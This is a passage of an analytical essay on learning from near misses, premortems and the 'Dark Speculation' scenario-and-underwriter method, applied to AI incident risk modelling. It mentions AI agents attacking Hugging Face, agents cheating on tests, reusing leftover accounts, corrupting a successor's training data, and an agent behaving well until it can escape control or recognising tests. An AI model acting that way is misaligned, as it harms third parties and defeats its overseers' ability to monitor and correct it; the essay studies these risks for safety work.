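Near misses are also hard to turn into probabilities. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of surveillance at four airports. No two aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The last column below divides the number of those close calls by the number of times aircraft interacted.

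| Airport | Near collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions but a slightly lower rate per interaction than Minneapolis. Georgetown says aircraft in Atlanta came close to colliding 31% more often than in Minneapolis, so it must have used another denominator, perhaps the number of flights. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta is more dangerous or just better at handling aircraft that are close together. Even with the right denominator, answering that requires knowing how often a near collision becomes a real one.

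A study of banks gives more direct evidence that near misses can teach something that disasters do not. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, examined whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive if other institutions had failed or nearly failed. The near-failures of other banks helped more than their failures. The failures and near-failures of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mainly make home loans, were equally useful to them. Banks also benefited more from trouble in their own area than from trouble elsewhere.

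Near-failures may be instructive because a bank that recovers shows others how to recover, and its managers are still around to explain what they did. But a recovering local economy could also save weak banks and help neighbouring banks, which would make the near-failures look more instructive than they were.

A bank's own narrow escapes are less reliably useful. In *Organizational Learning from Extreme Performance Experience*, Kim, Kim and Miner (2009) studied US banks founded between 1984 and 1998. They found that experience of recovering from trouble helped a bank survive only when the bank had enough of that experience, and that a small amount could do harm. A company that has survived one near miss may therefore have learned little from it beyond its ability to survive.

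UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, who found that organisations go through cycles of learning and forgetting, and usually learn just after a serious accident. If organisations also forget what they learn from near misses, a safeguard that a company adds after one may not last until the company needs it.

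The AI incidents of July 2026 include a success and a failure in responding to warnings. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bank study would suggest this response, because the two companies run similar tests on similar systems. OpenAI, however, did not heed its own warning in June.

### What pilots learn from close calls

The studies of airlines and banks did not measure what anyone was thinking. Morris and Moore (2000), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, came closer by examining the counterfactuals in reports that experienced pilots had written after dangerous incidents, and by running experiments in which college students flew a simulator. They expected people to learn more if they thought about how they themselves could have made things go better, and less if they were accountable to superiors in an organisation. Both the pilots'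 reports and the experiments supported this.

The helpful thoughts were upward counterfactuals, which fits Roese's explanation that a better version of events often contains a plan.

The written reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because a counterfactual and a lesson can be the same thought in different words. A pilot who writes "if I had checked the altimeter" has nearly written the lesson "check the altimeter". In the simulator experiments, researchers randomly assigned students to different kinds of accountability, not to upward or downward thoughts, so the results are better evidence about the effect of accountability than about the effect of imagining a better or worse outcome.

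Accountability may not always be harmful. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock (2000) compared people held accountable only for their results with people held accountable for how they made their decisions. The second group's reactions to a clear win and to a win that was nearly a loss differed more than the first group's did. A manager who wants her staff to take near misses seriously should therefore ask them to justify their decisions even when the results are good.

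Counterfactuals can also lead people to the wrong safeguard. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) reports experiments in which many participants who had generated counterfactuals chose remedies that focused on human error, even in a setting where such remedies were not otherwise appealing. The same mistake could happen after an AI incident. If the first counterfactual that comes to mind is that an engineer should have read an alert sooner, a company may retrain the engineer and leave its agents with the same access.

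NASA is developing exercises in which pilots say what they would have done in someone else's incident. *What Would You Have Done?* (2025) describes how NASA chooses suitable reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Of the reports with more than 170 words, 29.3% were suitable, compared with 3.6% of the shorter ones. The brief descriptions that AI companies must send to California are therefore unlikely to contain enough detail for this kind of exercise. NASA still plans to study how the type of question and the setting affect learning.

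### Imagining failure in advance

The premortem, a related method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, starts with a plan instead of a past event. Just before committing to a project, a team imagines that a year has passed and the project has failed miserably, then discusses why. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. An AI company could do the same before a test, without waiting for a near miss, by imagining that its agents had attacked a stranger.

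Supporters of the premortem often cite experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989 on prospective hindsight, which means imagining that a future event has already happened. The experiments were about how people explain events, and someone can give more reasons for an outcome without being any better at predicting whether it will happen. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study from a US health centre, makes the result sound like an improvement in prediction when it states that prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%".

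Suppose a team lists ten reasons why an AI test might go wrong, then adds three more after a premortem. The additions improve its threat model if at least one is a real danger, but not if all three are far-fetched. Nobody can tell which is the case without testing the reasons or waiting to see what happens.

The premortem may well make people less confident, but not necessarily more accurate. If a project has an 80% chance of success and a premortem lowers the team's estimate from 90% to 60%, the team has gone from 10 points too high to 20 points too low. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* discusses the premortem as a possible remedy for overconfidence but reports finding no empirical evidence for it.

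The health centre used the method more modestly. Staff imagined that a new procedure for helping patients quit smoking had failed at their clinic, wrote down possible reasons, and suggested solutions. The reasons do not have to be accurate forecasts for this purpose, as long as some of them identify problems the clinic can fix cheaply.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for combining imagined AI disasters with probabilities. Under the proposal, one group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. A second group, made up of insurance underwriters or people with similar skills, estimates how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost. An agency combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions another story.

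The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already does something like this. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 am on a Tuesday. No such attack had ever happened. These details let an insurer look up which of its customers are downwind, which it couldn't do if asked only about "a terrorist attack in a city".

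Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes. Observed events have already happened, imagined events have been described but have not happened, and unimagined events are ones no one has thought of. Events can move only from unimagined to imagined to observed. Writing a story about an event moves it out of the unimagined class before it can do any damage. A near miss is an observed event, but its worse versions are imagined events, so Woo's search could be one way to produce such stories.

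The model's estimate of risk covers the observed and imagined classes. In its simplest form, leaving out gradual changes in risk, it is:

expected yearly loss = (λ_O × ξ_O) + (λ_I × ξ_I)

Here λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event. O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones. An analyst can calculate both numbers from records for observed events, but relies on the underwriters for imagined ones.

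In a hypothetical example, AI agents leak a company's data once every five years at a cost of $10 million, an average of $2 million a year. Underwriters also expect an agent to damage thousands of businesses through a software update once every 200 years at a cost of $2 billion, an average of $10 million a year. The total expected loss is $12 million a year, of which $10 million comes from a kind of event that has not yet happened.

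Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does not speculate systematically and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. Her estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ_I × ξ_I. If she notices a fifth of the imagined risk, her estimate is $4 million a year, which is $8 million too low.

This result depends on the underwriters being roughly right. If the update disaster should be expected once every 200 years but they say once every 50, they will value it at $40 million a year. Their total of $42 million will then be $30 million too high, and the analyst who mostly ignored the danger will be closer to the truth. In this example, speculation makes the estimate worse whenever the underwriters overstate the imagined risk by more than 80%. People who have just read a vivid story can easily overstate a risk by that much.

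*Dark Speculation* calls this problem "hyperanxiety". A frightening story could push the estimate past the threshold at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the process can cause a false alarm. Carpenter and colleagues expect separate underwriters to be more sceptical, and show that this helps if the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. Research on support theory gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because a detailed list can inflate estimates even among people who did not write it.

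The model has other assumptions that real AI incidents may violate:

| Assumption | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody forgets an observed or imagined event | Organisations go through periods of forgetting, according to UT Austin |
| One catastrophe does not make another more likely | At AISI, later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind |
| Each round of speculation is independent | Writers may produce variations on stories they already know |
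| Errors in the estimated losses average out to zero | A frightening story may push every underwriter's estimate upwards |

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They point out that attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness, but argue that the basic case for speculation still holds. They also claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That is true for finding paths, but the invented example shows that biased speculation can be worse than none for estimating probabilities.

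The proposal may be most useful for choosing safeguards. Carpenter and colleagues want at least one step in a story to be pivotal, meaning that a different action there would have prevented the loss. In one of their stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. A reader can see several places to intervene. Developers could watch for requests for help designing nerve agents, and the authorities could respond to a suspicious request by checking laboratories for the ingredients. These measures might be worth taking even if nobody can say whether the risk of the attack is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

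*Dark Speculation* gives a mathematical argument about what speculation would achieve under certain conditions. It does not compare any underwriters' estimates with later AI losses, so it provides no field evidence. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it.

### When past events are a poor guide

Starting from real events limits speculation, but it can also focus an analyst on the wrong events. In *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (The Daily Universe, 2016), Madsen said that airlines focus more on risks that have caused accidents than on those that could cause them in future. An AI company could make the same mistake by spending a year analysing worse versions of the Hugging Face attack. It would then understand attacks during hacking tests very well but might overlook an agent quietly corrupting the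 data used to train its successor.

A company can reduce this problem by choosing some incidents at random and others by potential severity, instead of starting with those in the news. Madsen also recommends looking at events that an industry once considered unacceptable but now sees often. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines jet came in steeply and fast at Burbank, California, went off the end of the runway, broke through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made the same kind of approach before without an accident. Agents that cheat on tests may be the best equivalent for AI companies, because they have become so common.

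Another difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. A probability based on Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in July would be badly wrong for Claude Opus 5.5, if the newer model's good behaviour in AISI's simulations is real. Barriers can also become less effective without being altered. For example, a maintainer who reliably spots a clumsy fake reviewer may be fooled by a model that writes more convincing messages.

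A path to harm stays relevant longer than an estimate of its probability. Fake endorsements of malicious code will remain a threat for as long as people rely on other people's reviews, so an analyst can keep that path in her threat model and test each new AI model on it. Touzet and colleagues similarly recommend that developers keep updating their risk models with results from tests and incidents. This works for dangers that carry over from one model to the next, but it reveals much less about what a stronger model might do that no earlier one could.

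The most serious objection is that the worst threats may leave no near misses. An agent that wanted to escape its developers' control, and could plan for it, would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. Carpenter and colleagues add that such an agent might prefer actions that people had not imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret for this reason, although this would make it harder for companies to learn from each other.

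Suppose that 80% of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from paths that give no warning. If an analyst halved the remaining 20% by studying near misses, she would reduce the total risk by only a tenth. That could still be an excellent use of her time, since a tenth of a catastrophic risk is a lot. But she would be seriously mistaken to conclude from a year without near misses that the other 80% had gone away.

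The agents that attacked Hugging Face seldom tried to hide from people. Near misses therefore seem likely to be informative about careless agents like these, and companies will need other methods for patient ones. They can at least use a premortem or a round of dark speculation to consider an agent that waits, because neither requires an incident. Developers can also test whether a model behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching, although this may fail if the model recognises the test.

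People rarely check their scenarios against later events. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what qualifies. After a workshop with 22 experts, they listed how to validate risk models as one of the field's open questions. A downward counterfactual is especially hard to check because the event it describes did not happen. But analysts can test the predictions of a threat model they build from it.

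### A trial that could settle the matter

In the simplest test, two teams would get the same records of, say, 40 AI near misses and the same number of hours. One team would construct worse versions of each incident, and the other would do an ordinary review of what went wrong and why. Both would then write threat models, and judges would score those threat models against incidents from the following year.

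Two teams would not be enough, because one might have better people. The organisers should recruit many small teams and assign the methods at random. They could also add teams that run a premortem without seeing any incidents, to test whether the incident records help.

Each team would submit three things, one for each kind of improvement:

| What the team submits | How the judges score it |
|---|---|
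| Up to 20 harmful paths, each with a type of system, an action, the barriers that fail and the harm | The share of later incidents that match a path on the list |
| Probabilities for a fixed set of questions about the coming year | The average squared error |
| Up to five safeguards, in order of priority | The share of later incidents that the safeguards would have stopped |

Without the limit of 20 paths, the longest list would win. The paths also have to be specific, since "an agent does something harmful online" would match almost anything. The judges should not know which team or method produced a path, and they should agree on what counts as a match before the year begins.

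The squared error, or Brier score, penalizes a team for exaggerating. The judges square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), then average the results. A lower score is better. If only one of ten events happens, a team that gave each a 30% chance scores 0.13, while one that gave each a 10% chance scores 0.09. The first team might still have discovered more paths, so the judges should not combine the scores into a single number.

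If the paths from one method matched 50% of later incidents and those from the other matched 30%, the trial would need about 95 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each method's paths are pooled into one list, and that an incident that matches one list is no more likely to match the other. METR's collection had only 44 cases. The organisers would therefore have to include minor incidents, and should find some of them by reading randomly chosen records, so that the scores do not depend only on what companies decide to publish.

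A good prediction could also lead a company to prevent the incident it describes. If a team warns that agents can reach the internet through a particular service and the company closes the gap, no incident will follow and the team will get no credit. The organisers could keep the lists sealed for a year, but they could not responsibly hide a serious and immediate danger. They should pass on urgent warnings at once and score them separately, by testing whether an agent could have used the path before the company closed it.

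Judging whether a safeguard "would have stopped" an incident requires an upward counterfactual, which is prone to wishful thinking. Adding the safeguard and running the agent again could settle some cases. A more convincing but slower test would be for a company to introduce the recommended safeguards in a randomly chosen half of its projects and compare the number of incidents in each half.

The organisers could also run a cheap preliminary version with language models whose training data ends before the later incidents happened. They would give the models old near misses, ask some for downward counterfactuals and others for an ordinary review, and score the results immediately. A method that helps language models may not help people, but the trial would let the organisers test their rules for matching paths to incidents before asking anyone to wait a year.

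If the teams that used downward counterfactuals anticipated more of the later incidents but gave worse probabilities, companies should use the method to look for dangers and have other people estimate the risks. If these teams did no better on any of the three scores, the extra hours would be hard to justify. Either result would provide little evidence about the worst outcomes, because a year of minor incidents cannot show which team was right about a catastrophe.
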